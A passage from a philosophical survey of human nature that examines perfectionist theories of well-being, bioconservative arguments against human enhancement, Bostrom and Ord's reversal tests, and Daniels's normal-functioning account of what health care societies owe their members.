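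The post made fuller use of Angela's abilities and was more admirable, so a perfectionist should apparently say that she was better off for taking it. Haybron thinks she clearly sacrificed some of her well-being. One might object that a truly virtuous person wouldn't regard taking the post as a sacrifice. Haybron answers that if her superiors treated her decision as a matter of course, she would rightly feel insulted, and that she would have less self-respect if she didn't.

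Antti Kauppinen has suggested two ways to accommodate Angela's retirement. The first is that each human capacity should be central to a person's life at some point, and it is now the turn of Angela's social and emotional capacities. Bradford worries that the capacities for pain and sadness would also be due a turn. The second is that human life has a natural rhythm, with hard work in one's prime and ease later on. Neither suggestion helps Bertie, who is young and has done no hard work to rest from.

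Since Hurka doesn't claim that development is good for the person, he can also reply that Angela's years in the post made her life better without making it better *for her*. This is consistent, but it loses the explanation of why a person's good differs from a cat's, which was part of the view's original appeal.

Haybron's other main case shows that "perfection" can mean two things. Frank, a successful artist, adopts Dennis, a severely disabled child whose parents have died. Caring for him leaves little time for demanding art, sailing, chess, jazz or friends. The adoption makes Frank's life more admirable, but he uses fewer of his capacities. If perfection means being admirable, perfectionists must say the adoption made Frank better off, which is hard to believe. If it means using one's capacities, they can say he lost something by adopting Dennis, but they give up the traditional connection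 between living well and being good. Perfectionists who never wanted that connection can accept this, but Angela's case still counts against them, because she also used her capacities more fully in her post.

### Pain

Most people think pain is bad because it hurts. Perfectionists need to explain its badness in terms of capacities, and the simplest explanation is that pain stops people from functioning well. Haybron asks whether the suffering of young leukaemia patients is bad only because it inhibits their functioning. We usually restore people's functioning partly to relieve their suffering, and painkillers can themselves inhibit functioning. Kauppinen (2023), in *Telic Perfectionism and the Badness of Pain*, points out that a piercing headache and a blissful massage may equally prevent someone from contemplating the heavens, but the headache is far worse.

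In later work, Bradford distinguishes a capacity, the activity of using it, and what that activity produces. Practical reason, for example, produces achievements when it goes well and failures when it goes badly, and she counts the failures as bad in themselves. She treats pain as one such failure, since nearly everyone has the standing aim of feeling good and not bad.

Kauppinen objects that this makes the badness of pain depend too much on the sufferer's aims. If we could remove the practical reason of someone in agony while leaving the agony unchanged, Bradford's account implies that this should take away what was bad about it, but doing so would not be merciful. Infants raise the same difficulty, since they plausibly have no such standing aims. Fletcher (2022), in *A Painful End for Perfectionism?*, concludes that Bradford improves on earlier perfectionists but still can't account for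 all the pains that are bad for people.

Kauppinen tries to find the aim in the pain itself. Unpleasant experiences push us to get rid of them or their causes, and he argues that the capacity to have them achieves its aim only when none remain. So while pain lasts, a capacity that partly defines who we are is failing to achieve its aim, and the more intense the pain, the further the capacity is from achieving it. This explanation applies to infants and does make the badness of pain depend on how it feels.

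One could object that when pain makes a child drop a hot pan, the capacity for pain is working well. Kauppinen can reply that an alarm also works well by ringing until someone puts out the fire. It is harder to see why failing to meet a standard built into a feeling should be bad for the person feeling it. A smoke alarm that goes on ringing in an empty house harms nobody. Kauppinen answers that feelings, unlike alarms, are part of who people are. That seems true, but someone who thinks pain is bad simply because it hurts could say the same without mentioning aims.

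Kauppinen's account also replaces human nature with "self-defining capacities", the capacities whose functioning makes someone the particular subject they are. In adults, these include reason and the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experience. They would matter in the same way to a being of another species.

### Whether values choose the essence

Perfectionists have answered many of these objections by changing the list of human capacities or the account of what it takes to exercise them. Kitcher makes the more general charge that they choose the human essence to fit values they already hold. Hurka says that rationality is essential to being human, but Kitcher gives examples of human beings who lack it, and of others who lack the physical capacities on Hurka's list. Hurka calls these individuals "almost-human" and proposes extending to them some of the responses we owe to others. Gilabert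 says that the label "leaves an awful taste in the mouth". It also suggests that rationality is on the list because of a prior admiration for reasoning rather than a discovery about the species.

This leaves perfectionists with a dilemma. If they describe human nature without using values, the description will include worthless capacities and may leave out important ones. If they use values to decide what to include, they can't then explain those values by appealing to human nature.

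Gilabert thinks the circle is only apparent. A doctor infers an infection from a fever, though the infection explains the fever. Similarly, the fact that knowledge is good for people may be our evidence that reasoning is a central capacity, while the centrality of reasoning explains why knowledge is good. This answers the charge of circularity, but it doesn't show that we would ever follow the evidence to an unwelcome conclusion. Dorsey argued in an earlier paper that no discovery about human nature, however convincing, would change our minds about which lives go well. If he is right, our account of human nature will always fit our values, because we would revise any account that didn't.

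Von Kriegstein shows what a perfectionist would have to do to avoid this. The theory would need a principle that developing and exercising central human capacities is good for people, along with accounts of which capacities are central and what developing and exercising them involves. Only the principle could contain a value judgment. If the two accounts were purely descriptive and still yielded a convincing list of goods, they would lend the theory impressive support. He argues that purely descriptive accounts don't yield convincing results even for knowledge and achievement, which perfectionists regard as their best examples.

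Knowledge and achievement both require success. Someone who reasons carefully from misleading evidence ends up with a false belief, but has exercised theoretical rationality just as well as someone whose evidence was sound. Von Kriegstein also imagines two equally outstanding young women who send equally strong applications to the same university in successive years. The university accepts one and rejects the other only because it gave an unusual number of places to rowers in the second woman's year. Only the woman who was accepted has achieved something, though both have exercised their capacities equally.

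Perfectionists could say that the extra value of success is an illusion, but few people would believe that. Or they could follow the philosopher George Sher, who holds that many human capacities have built-in goals and that value lies in reaching them. Sher makes a good case that reasoning about the world aims at truth. But a lucky guess can be true without being knowledge, and von Kriegstein doubts that reaching a goal means exercising the capacity better. The rejected applicant aimed at success and pursued it just as competently. The reply that success must count because it is obviously better than failure relies on the value judgment that the theory was meant to explain.

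Von Kriegstein concludes that defenders of perfectionism can't support it by pointing out how neatly it unifies knowledge, friendship and achievement, because they used that list to work out the theory's details. They have to defend the principle itself. He does not claim to have refuted perfectionism. Bradford grants that if every particular account of the central capacities failed, this would be good evidence against the general claim.

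### Why developing a nature should be good at all

Bradford thinks that even if perfectionists found a set of human capacities that matched the list of goods, they would still face what she calls the "deep problem" of explaining why it is good to develop human capacities. Showing that all the goods have something in common isn't enough. Someone's favourite films might all be Danish, but that wouldn't explain what is good about them.

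Bradford considers several answers. One appeals to a deeper value, such as the "organic unity" that Robert Nozick thought makes things valuable. But if organic unity explains why developing human capacities is good, human nature seems to matter only by coincidence. Another answer is that "flourishing" simply means living well, so it makes no sense to ask why flourishing is good. Bradford replies that this explains only what it is to be a good human being. People belong to many kinds, and we can still ask why it is good to be a good instance of this one.

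Her own answer is that every theory of well-being has the same problem. Hedonists can't say why pleasure is good for us, and desire theorists can't say why getting what we want is. The point is fair, but it only shows that perfectionism is no worse off than its rivals. It also weakens the claim that perfectionism explains more than a list of goods does, since a defender of the list can say that there is no further explanation of why its items are good for us.

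Prinzing thinks perfectionism can explain each of its rival theories. A hedonist could say that pleasure is good for people because they are fundamentally subjects of experience, and a desire theorist could say that satisfying desires is good for them because they are fundamentally desirers. We could then choose between the theories by asking what we most fundamentally are. This gives perfectionism a useful role, but it doesn't answer Bradford, who can still ask why fulfilling one's nature is good. It also makes our biological species only one of several possible accounts of our nature.

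Shea and Kintz think the medieval philosopher Thomas Aquinas fully explained why developing human nature is good. According to Aquinas, being and goodness are the same thing described in two ways, and calling something good adds only that it is desirable. Shea and Kintz illustrate this with a cheetah. A cub can't yet run at 70 miles an hour. An adult lying in the grass has the power to do so but isn't using it, and when she runs she is most completely what a cheetah is. In that sense she has more being, though she doesn't exist any more than she did before. If being and goodness are the same, she also has more goodness. Human beings likewise become more complete by developing and exercising their capacities, so on this view nothing further is needed to explain why doing so is good.

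Shea and Kintz follow Aquinas in treating badness as the lack of something a thing ought to have, given its nature. Being unable to run, for example, is bad for a cheetah but not for a maple tree. Disease is a lack of health, and loneliness is a lack of friendship. This account is meant to answer the obvious objection that if everything that exists is good, diseases and atrocities must be good too.

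Shea and Kintz claim only that the deep problem disappears if Aquinas was right about being and goodness. Hurka thinks Aquinas's doctrine adds nothing and that perfectionists should discard it. Shea and Kintz reply that anyone who distinguishes goodness from being must say what goodness adds, and that whatever it adds must exist and so be a kind of being. But to call something good may be to say that it is worth wanting, rather than that it has an extra ingredient. The dispute is about whether everything is worth wanting to the extent that it is actual.

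The solution also leaves the earlier problems unsolved. People who become expert torturers fulfil a potential too, so Shea and Kintz have to limit the claim to *characteristic* human capacities. They leave open how to identify these, and Kitcher's charge applies to that choice. Pain is another difficulty, because a headache doesn't seem to be merely the absence of something, though loneliness may be.

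### Neanderthals and valuers

Dorsey builds on the idea that people belong to many kinds. He is a human being, but also a philosopher, an omnivore and a fan of the Kansas City Royals baseball team. Nobody thinks his good consists in flourishing as an omnivore, so perfectionists need a reason to think it consists in flourishing as a human.

Dorsey imagines that Neanderthals never died out. They can't interbreed with humans, but they don't differ significantly from them in intelligence or language. Over time the two species come to share towns, institutions and lifelong friendships. If a person's good is flourishing as a member of their species, then what is good for a Neanderthal is fundamentally different from what is good for her human neighbour. Dorsey finds this absurd. He thinks species might matter when choosing a partner, but can't make that much difference to what a good life is.

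A perfectionist might reply that the two natures would overlap so much that nearly the same things would be good for both neighbours. But we can change the case to reduce the overlap. Suppose that making music is characteristic of humans but not of Neanderthals, and that two friends, one of each species, are equally unmusical and equally happy about it. On the traditional view, only the human's life lacks something. If that seems wrong, then the friends' own capacities and concerns are what matter, not what is typical of their species.

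Shea and Kintz, following Kraut, defend appealing to the species because some things are good or bad for all human beings, whatever their individual make-up or community. Loneliness might be an example, but it would presumably be just as bad for Dorsey's Neanderthals, so being human can't explain why it is bad.

Other perfectionists, such as David Brink, use "human" to mean beings who can deliberate and take responsibility for what they do, not members of the biological species. That answers the objection about Neanderthals, but Dorsey points out that the word "human" then adds nothing to the theory, since there could be responsible beings of other species and some human beings can't deliberate. He also doubts that responsibility is the right category. It helps to explain why we blame people, but that doesn't show that it determines what benefits them.

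Dorsey himself proposes "valuer" as the relevant category. A valuer can care about things for their own sake, not just feel an urge for them. The values that count here are those concerning one's own life. To flourish as a valuer, a person must have values that fit together, and what they value must come about. Dorsey leaves open whether some things, such as the suffering of children, are unfit to be valued. On this account, farming is good only for people who value it, and Bertie's afternoon is good for him because he values such afternoons. Dorsey chooses this category because a person's good shouldn't be something they are indifferent to. It would be strange to tell people that their lives are going well because of roles or jobs that they loathe.

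This is close to the view that people benefit from getting what they want, although Dorsey says that flourishing as a valuer is good in itself and the things valued are not. A drawback is that cats, Dorsey's starting example, are not valuers on his account, and neither are small infants. He has to find other categories for them and leaves that for another occasion. Bradford's question also applies here, since we can ask why it is good to flourish as a valuer. Dorsey answers that the connection between what people value and what is good for them is intuitively clear. Many readers will agree, but hedonists can say the same about pleasure.

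In Dorsey's theory, human nature is still good evidence of what will benefit a stranger, because it helps to explain why most people value company and dislike pain. But when someone's values are unusual, what benefits them depends on those values. A traditional perfectionist could try to restore the role of human nature by claiming that it is unfitting for a human being not to care about, say, music. We would then have to ask whether the same indifference is fitting in a Neanderthal, which would raise the original difficulty again.

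Gilabert reaches a similar conclusion without making everything depend on what people value. He thinks some capacities are valuable, that it is good for those who have them to develop them, and that it adds nothing to say that they belong to human nature. As a test, he asks whether people could have reason to give themselves capacities humans lack, such as a cat's night vision or a dolphin's sonar, and he thinks that in some cases they could. If so, developing one's capacities may be an important part of a good life, but the limits of human nature don't determine which capacities are worth having.

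## The view that human nature should be preserved

Biomedical technologies might one day let people change human nature, and several well-known writers think we should refuse to do so, or at least hold back. The literature calls these writers bioconservatives, though some belong to the political left. Some of them value human nature for its own sake. Others want to protect something else, such as equal rights or a certain way of loving children, which they believe depends on leaving human nature largely alone. This second argument would fail if what they want to protect could survive a change in human nature.

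### Rights and equal standing

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that equal rights rest on a nature all human beings share. He defines human nature as the behaviour and traits that are typical of the species and come from genes rather than the environment. People differ in strength, intelligence and skin colour, yet most of us think they all deserve the same basic respect. Fukuyama infers that something which earns this respect must remain when we set the differences aside, and he calls it Factor X. It is the whole made up of moral choice, reason, language, sociability, emotion and consciousness, rather than any one of them. He thinks all humans have a genetic endowment that lets them develop it. If biotechnology changed that endowment for only some people, equal rights might lose their basis in a common nature.

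On this argument, human nature matters because it is the source of each person's claim to respect, and not only as a useful means to equality. But Fukuyama defines human nature by what is typical, and a right that everyone has can't depend on traits that some people lack. Some children, for example, will never speak or make a moral choice. Most enhancements also wouldn't remove anything on his list, since someone with an excellent memory and a resistance to cancer still reasons, chooses and feels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) entry warns against confusing "human" as a member of the species with "human" as a member of the moral community. Given that distinction, someone could leave the species without losing any rights.

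Enhancement might still threaten equality by producing beings whose interests counted for more than ours, or who believed that theirs did. The legal scholar George Annas fears that such beings could enslave or exterminate ordinary humans, and he has called for a treaty to protect the species. That is a reason to be careful about creating anyone so powerful, but powerful visitors from another planet would pose the same danger. Fukuyama also blames the failure of communism on its disregard for people's natural tendency to favour their relatives and their own property. He is using human nature as evidence of which institutions will work, which gives us no reason to keep the tendency if we could change it.

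Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher, worries more about enhanced people's relationship to whoever designed them than about what they would be like. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003) he considers parents who choose their child's genes, for example to make her musical. Parents also shape their children by bringing them up, but a teenager can resist her upbringing and give up the piano, whereas she can't argue with her genes. Habermas thinks she may be unable to see herself as the sole author of her life, or as the equal of people who made a decision about her that she could never make about them. He allows genetic treatment for grave diseases, because we can presume that the future person would agree to it.

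For Habermas, then, leaving nature alone protects freedom and equality. Because nobody chose a child's ordinary genes, they don't threaten the child's standing, and it makes no difference whether they are typically human. His objection would apply to parents who selected an embryo for average height because they wanted an average child, but not to a lottery that gave children entirely new traits at random.

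Habermas's critics reply that a stronger immune system or a better memory would serve whatever plans a child later made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that people form an identity by reflecting on what they value, and that we have to ask whether each enhancement would weaken that ability. A drug that made people conformist would weaken it, but better hearing presumably wouldn't. Habermas could answer that the damage comes from knowing that someone else intended you to be this way. But many children already know that their parents had them to carry on the farm, and some of them still choose other work.

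### Limits and gifts

Leon Kass, a physician who chaired the United States President's Council on Bioethics, defends the human life cycle. In his essay *L'Chaim and Its Limits* (2001), he argues that people take life seriously because it is short. He asks whether professional tennis players would enjoy playing a quarter more tennis. He thinks people who could expect to live indefinitely would have less reason to begin anything today and couldn't show the nobility of spending a short life on something worthwhile. He also suspects that those who long for immortality want something that more years could not give them.

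On the arguments so far, the limits of human life are valuable for what they make possible. But Kass also thinks that living through childhood, maturity and old age, fully aware of each, is part of flourishing. This comes close to saying that the human life cycle matters in itself.

It is harder to say why the life cycle should be its present length. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, point out that an average lifespan of about seventy years is very recent, and that for most of history most people died before forty. Kass could reply that the greatest age people reach has changed much less than the average. But a life of 150 years would still have seasons and an end, so his argument is much stronger against immortality than against another few decades.

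In *The Case Against Perfection* (2007), Michael Sandel objects to the attitude behind enhancement, which he describes as a drive to mastery. He thinks we should see talents and children partly as gifts, and that good parents try to improve their children but also accept them as they come. He borrows the phrase "openness to the unbidden" for this acceptance. He also argues that successful people who remember that they didn't earn their gifts have a reason to share the rewards with the less fortunate. If everyone could choose their talents, he warns, the successful might feel they owed nothing, and we might blame the less fortunate for choosing badly.

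Human nature supports these attitudes because it is beyond our control. Its particular content matters little, since creatures with quite different talents could be just as grateful for them. One objection is that malaria is unbidden too. Sandel answers that medicine restores natural functions and so doesn't express the same ambition to master nature. But gratitude doesn't explain why normal functioning should matter. A couple who accept their child's deafness are at least as open to the unbidden as a couple who accept that their child can't sing, yet Sandel would let a surgeon treat the deafness. Pugh and colleagues add that parents can love a child and still want to change them, provided they want the change for the child's sake. Parents can have this motive whether they hire a violin teacher or alter a gene.

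### Goods that suit human beings

Natural-law theorists hold that reason can identify what fulfils human beings, and that morality requires us to respect it. Ryan Anderson and Christopher Tollefsen apply this approach in *Biotech Enhancement and Natural Law* (The New Atlantis, 2008). They begin by claiming that a person is a rational animal, not a mind that happens to have a body. Such a creature has several basic goods, which are worth pursuing for their own sake, including life and health, knowledge, beauty, skilled work and play, friendship, marriage, and harmony within oneself.

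Anderson and Tollefsen first rule out methods that harm these goods. This excludes much of the research, because they count embryos as persons. They also object to making children outside sexual union. Then they ask two questions about the result.

- *Does the enhancement give people more of a basic good without damaging another?* Replacing soldiers' senses with navigation implants would fail if it left them unable to enjoy music or painting.
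- *Do people still achieve the good by their own activity?* Nobody could download a friendship, because friends have to commit themselves to each other.

Some defenders of this view see no objection in principle to larger lungs, perfect pitch, a brain implant that connects to the internet, or five or ten more healthy years, though they think centuries of extra life would be a curse. They say even large bodily changes would leave our nature intact, as long as we remained free and rational animals with the same basic goods. So on their account human nature matters in itself, but species-typical functioning does not, and the fact that most people lack perfect pitch is no reason to go without it.

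The requirement of activity is harder to defend. Proponents of the natural-law argument accept a pill for perfect pitch because it improves a capacity, but they think a pill for strength or wisdom would mean losing something. Yet strength is also a capacity, and a runner who starts out stronger can still train as hard as before. Kass similarly complains that education works through words and deeds the learner can understand, whereas a drug works on someone who plays no part in the process. The philosopher Frances Kamm replies that a person who thinks carefully and decides to take the drug has played a part. But nobody could become brave or loyal just by deciding to swallow something, and the natural-law argument is most convincing about such goods.

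The philosopher Nicholas Agar agrees that some goods suit human beings but doesn't claim they are the best possible goods. In *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2013), he argues that some experiences and ways of living are valuable relative to human capacities, so members of one species can rightly prize what would be worth little to another. Chess, for example, absorbs people because they can see some way ahead but not to the end. A mind that saw every line at once would find it about as interesting as noughts and crosses. Agar accepts moderate enhancement but objects to radical enhancement, which would take our abilities far beyond what is now possible for human beings. He argues that it would cut us off from the activities and people we care about.

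For Agar, human nature matters because certain goods depend on it. It doesn't have to be superior to any other nature, which makes his position easier to defend than most. A person can reasonably refuse to become so intelligent that her husband would bore her, even if she would have no regrets afterward. But the argument applies more to intelligence than to ageing, since a woman who aged very slowly could go on loving the same man and the same game. It also applies mainly to people who already have human attachments, because someone born with far greater capacities would never have had those attachments to lose.

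### Keeping what already has value

In *Rescuing conservatism*, G. A. Cohen (2011) argues for a bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with better ones. He admits that conservatives therefore "sacrifice value in order not to sacrifice things that have value".

Pugh and colleagues illustrate Cohen's view with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose the sculptor had made it from a unique material, and could now break it up to make an *Eve* that everyone agreed would be more beautiful. If beauty were all that mattered, he should go ahead. Cohen would say that we value this statue itself, not just the amount of beauty it contains. He calls this "particular value". Personal value, by contrast, depends on someone's relationship to a thing, as when a bride keeps her wedding dress although she could buy a finer one.

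Cohen thinks we have reason to preserve human nature, including its faults. He wouldn't want genetic manipulation to eliminate envy, because our bad traits are "part of the package that makes human beings the particular valuable creatures" we cherish. Another reason to preserve human beings, he says, is that "they are us". He also imagines a man who has gradually replaced his defective flesh, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial substitutes, and finds the scene ghastly.

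Many bioconservatives have to explain why a blind evolutionary process should have produced something special. Cohen's position avoids this difficulty, just as someone can oppose knocking down St Paul's without thinking it is the best possible cathedral. If we had evolved differently, Cohen could have defended that other nature instead.

But Cohen's argument protects only what already has value, and it doesn't establish that human nature as a whole is valuable. Allen Buchanan, for one, thinks human nature contains both good and bad. Calling envy part of a package doesn't show that we should keep it, since we can repair part of a cathedral and still preserve the whole. *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement* (2016), a later paper by the three philosophers who discuss *David*, considers how Cohen might fill this gap. He could say that human beings are valuable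 because they are rational and self-conscious. That is plausible, but improving someone's memory destroys neither quality. It is also unclear what existing thing the argument would protect. Particular people exist, but "humanity" may be only a name for them, in which case the argument hardly applies to children who haven't been born.

Cohen's own examples also allow a good deal of change. He wanted All Souls College in Oxford to remain what it is, though not exactly as it is. Pugh and colleagues observe that the college acquired plumbing and electricity without losing its identity, whereas turning the chapel into a gym would threaten that identity. They also imagine a husband, Charles, who takes a drug to reduce the envy that is wrecking his marriage. He is trying to conserve the marriage, which he values more than his envy. Drugs that prevented the loss of hearing, memory and strength in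 old age would likewise preserve valuable things that nature destroys. Cohen's attitude gives most support to those who oppose sudden and radical breaks, such as the proposal that all future children should be girls, which the philosopher Robert Sparrow has discussed.

Even then, other considerations can outweigh it, and Cohen says justice always does. He argued elsewhere that justice should remove disadvantages due to bad luck. Being born with few talents is clearly bad luck, so by his own principles justice might require a great deal of genetic enhancement. McPherson, in *Existential Conservatism*, also thinks Cohen's view of luck conflicts with Cohen's affection for the world as it is.

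The remark that "they are us" suggests a different defence, based on loyalty. Bernard Williams thought that if we hear there are human beings in a burning building, we need no further reason to rescue them. The 2016 paper changes the case so that everyone inside is permanently unconscious. The rescue becomes less urgent, which suggests that we were responding to persons, not to members of our species. The paper nevertheless argues that some loyalty to humanity is reasonable, because human beings share a history that has produced science, art and much happiness. This loyalty might justify saving a human rather than an equally good-natured alien, or refusing to let a superior species replace us. But it is loyalty to people with whom we share a history, and they would still share that history if they lived to 150.

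Philosophers also disagree about why existing things should have any priority. Quigley's *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (2024) appeals to the pain of losing what we are attached to. If that is the whole explanation, preserving human nature matters because losing it would hurt people, and it matters less to anyone who would be glad to see it go. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) notes that we can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as valuable in itself. Someone who accepts that can preserve *David* and still aim to produce as much value as possible.

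### The reversal tests

Many people think that raising human intelligence would do more harm than good, even if the method were perfectly safe, because people might become bored more quickly or invent worse weapons, for example. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suspect that such judgments often come from status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. They cite a survey of two groups of electricity customers in California, one of which had a much more reliable supply than the other. Both groups considered the same six combinations of price and reliability. Among those with the reliable supply, 60.2% preferred to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper service that the other group had. In the other group, 58.3% preferred their own unreliable service and 5.8% wanted the better one.

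The reversal test is meant to detect this bias in arguments about consequences. It has four steps.

1. Take a quantity that critics don't want to increase, such as average intelligence.
2. Ask whether reducing it would be good. Hardly anyone thinks that we would gain from being less intelligent.
3. If a small change in either direction would make things worse, the present level must be a local optimum, like the top of a hill from which every path leads down.
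4. Most points on a landscape aren't hilltops. So critics owe us an explanation of why we happen to be standing on one, and if they have none, we should suspect bias.

Sometimes there is a good explanation. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and we would have to alter clothes, vehicles and buildings. Bostrom and Ord think the burden of adjusting to greater intelligence would be small by comparison, since schools rewrite their curricula anyway and the benefits would be permanent. Critics can also appeal to the risk of unknown harms, but there may be unknown benefits too. If a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of ours with much smaller brains, had debated whether to acquire minds like ours, they could not have foreseen music or poetry.

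Another possible explanation is that becoming much cleverer would turn people into different people, so those who exist now wouldn't benefit. Bostrom and Ord reply that children change enormously as they grow up, and we don't think this is bad for them. Agar could say that growing up is part of a human life and becoming posthuman is not, but he would then need to explain why it matters whether a change is part of a human life.

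The double reversal test addresses all these explanations at once. Suppose that average intelligence is 100 and a poison enters the water supply that will lower it by 10 points. Nobody can remove the poison, but a safe gene therapy permanently adds 10 points. Most people would take the therapy, so the average stays at 100. Years later the poison is about to disappear, and intelligence will rise to 110 unless someone intervenes. Bostrom and Ord think it would be absurd to add more poison to keep the average at 100. If it is better to let the average rise to 110 here, after allowing for every drawback and risk, it is hard to see why using the therapy to reach 110 in a world without poison would have worse consequences.

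Not all the conservatives are vulnerable to these tests. Sandel thinks that parents already try to control their children too much, so he would welcome a change in the other direction and, as Bostrom and Ord concede, may pass. Kass's council is more vulnerable. In *Beyond Therapy*, it worried about longer lives and said that the present average lifespan was not ideal, but that it wouldn't favour reducing it. It didn't explain why both changes would be unwelcome. Bostrom and Ord admit that the test is less decisive when Kass and Agar object only to very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum.

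Cohen's more fundamental reply is that a valuable thing's existence is itself a reason to keep it. He doesn't claim that the present state is the best one available, so he has no coincidence to explain. In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel argues along these lines that a bias towards the status quo is sometimes fully rational. Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as irrational, so they must show that Cohen's attitude is mistaken before they can accuse him of it. Clarke (2016) argues that critics of a change can meet the burden of proof in a way Bostrom and Ord overlook, and that their test has fewer uses than they suppose.

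The poisoned water case is still a problem for anyone who uses Cohen's attitude to argue against cognitive enhancement. If we should cherish our present level of intelligence as we cherish *David*, we should feel at least some temptation to add more poison. A conservative could reply that adding poison, unlike doing nothing, is an attack on people. That may explain why adding it would be wrong, but not why hardly anyone would regret the rise to 110. Most of us seem to value human intelligence without being attached to its present level.

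### The risk of altering evolved systems

A more practical reason to be slow about changing human beings is that bodies are complicated and we didn't design them. Nick Bostrom accepts this too. In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), he and Anders Sandberg compare a human being to a machine built by a brilliant engineer whose plans we only partly understand. For any proposed enhancement, they suggest asking why evolution hasn't already produced it. If we can't answer, the change probably has a drawback we haven't noticed.

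They describe three kinds of good answer.

- *Conditions have changed.* A larger brain uses more energy and makes birth more dangerous. Those costs mattered more before food was plentiful and surgeons could perform caesareans.
- *Evolution favours something other than what we want.* Selection rewards leaving descendants. Cruelty and cheating may have helped some of our ancestors to do that, which is no reason to want them now.
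- *Evolution couldn't get there.* Some useful traits would need several mutations at once, each harmful on its own, and the right combination may never have occurred.

An enhancement that fits one of these descriptions has passed only a preliminary check, and researchers would still have to test it. We should probably leave the ratio of heart size to body size alone, for example, because Bostrom and Ord see no reason to think the demands on it have changed.

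Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan think that comparing evolution to an engineer gives evolution too much credit. In *Breaking Evolution's Chains* (2011), they argue that selection acts only on variations that happen to arise, isn't guided by future needs, and has no tendency to produce what is good for people. A gene that causes disease at seventy has little effect on how many children its carriers have, so selection does little to remove it. Deliberate changes could remove such a gene without the many early deaths through which selection usually works. Bostrom and Sandberg already allow for most of these limits, so the two pairs disagree largely about how much to trust evolution at the outset. Powell and Buchanan's criticism is strongest for traits that matter late in life, since there is little reason to trust evolution with those.

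Bostrom and Sandberg treat nature as at most evidence of what is safe. If decades of careful trials showed that a treatment to slow ageing was harmless, they would have no remaining objection to it, but Kass would still object.

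## The view that normal functioning marks what medicine owes people

Norman Daniels, an American political philosopher, argues that the health care a society must provide for all its members is the care that keeps them functioning normally or helps them to do so again. Insurers and public health services often follow a similar rule, paying for treatment but not for enhancement, and Daniels offers the best-known argument that this is fair.

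### From opportunity to health care

Daniels builds on the philosopher John Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity, which requires that people with similar talents and ambitions have similar chances, whatever their family background. Rawls was thinking mainly of access to jobs. Daniels extends the principle to the whole range of life plans people can reasonably choose among in their society, which he calls the normal opportunity range. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Access to Health Care*, he sets out the argument in five steps.

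1. To be healthy is to function normally, in roughly Boorse's sense.
2. Disease and disability reduce the range of life plans open to a person. Someone with untreated epilepsy, for example, can't plan to drive a bus.
3. Societies can do a good deal to keep people functioning normally, through medicine and clean water, and also through the way they distribute income and education.
4. Justice requires a society to protect its members' opportunities.
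5. So it must protect their normal functioning, and giving everyone access to a reasonable range of care is part of doing so.

The argument's moral force comes from its fourth step. Daniels doesn't say that a working nose is good in itself, so Nora would have only a weak claim to treatment if her gas alarm and date labels left her almost as free as Ruth to live as she liked. How much a condition matters also depends on the society. Dyslexia closes off more careers where most work involves reading, though Daniels counts it as a disorder everywhere.

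Falling below normal functioning doesn't guarantee treatment either. Daniels imagines Jack, whose only chance of survival is an experimental pancreas transplant. Jack has a right to health care, but whether it includes the transplant depends on how well the operation works, what it costs and who else needs the money. Since reasonable people disagree about such trade-offs, Daniels wants officials to settle them through a fair process in which they publish their reasons and revise their decisions when new evidence appears.

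The norm also limits what medicine owes people. People can always have more income, but Daniels says that with health we "must aim only for normal functioning for all". Opportunity alone probably cannot justify setting the limit there, and one of Daniels's own examples shows why. Suppose a form of anaemia leaves everyone in a society permanently tired. Nobody falls behind anyone else, but Daniels thinks the society should still treat it because it prevents people from carrying out otherwise reasonable plans. He measures functioning against what is normal for the species, not just for that society.

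In a second imagined society, everyone has ordinary stamina, and a safe drug would increase it enough to open up just as many new plans. If only opportunity matters, both societies have a similar reason to hand out their drugs, but under Daniels's ceiling only the first is required to. He could reply that gains matter more to people who start with less. That is plausible, but it would favour anyone with few opportunities, including people whose bodies work normally.

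### Two short boys

The standard test of the distinction between treatment and enhancement is a pair of cases that the paediatricians David Allen and Norman Fost published in 1990. Johnny and Billy are both eleven, and doctors expect each to reach about 160 centimetres (5 feet 3 inches) as an adult. Johnny has parents of average height but lacks growth hormone because of a brain tumour. Billy has normal hormone levels but very short parents. Suppose growth hormone injections would help both boys equally.

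On Boorse's definition, only Johnny has a pathological condition, so Daniels's theory supports treating only him. But both boys will face whatever disadvantages short men face in finding jobs or partners, because those depend on their height, not its cause.

Daniels replies in *Just Health* (2008) that equality of opportunity doesn't require us to eliminate all differences between people. Rawls's principle calls for equal opportunity among people with similar talents, and Daniels accepts the ordinary distribution of talents as the starting point. On this view Billy's height is like a poor singing voice, a disadvantage that justice doesn't require medicine to remove. But this states the theory's conclusion more than it explains it, since neither boy chose his height and both lose opportunities because of it.

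Rawls's theory may supply a further reason. Rawls treats society as a system of cooperation among people who function normally throughout their lives, and Daniels says that health care keeps real society as close as possible to this model. But Rawls assumed normal functioning to simplify the problem of justice, and that assumption doesn't show that an inch of height matters more for Johnny than for Billy.

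Daniels acknowledges that another principle could put the line elsewhere. Richard Arneson and G. A. Cohen think people should have equal opportunity for welfare or advantage. A health service based on their view might correct clumsiness or low intelligence even within the normal range. Someone could accept Daniels's first three steps, replace his principle in the fourth with theirs, and conclude that society should treat Billy too.

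In 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to decide whether Eli Lilly could market its growth hormone, Humatrope, for real children like Billy, who were short with no known cause. The transcript of its advisers' June meeting (FDA 2003) shows that officials worried about parents seeking the drug for children who were merely shorter than they would like.

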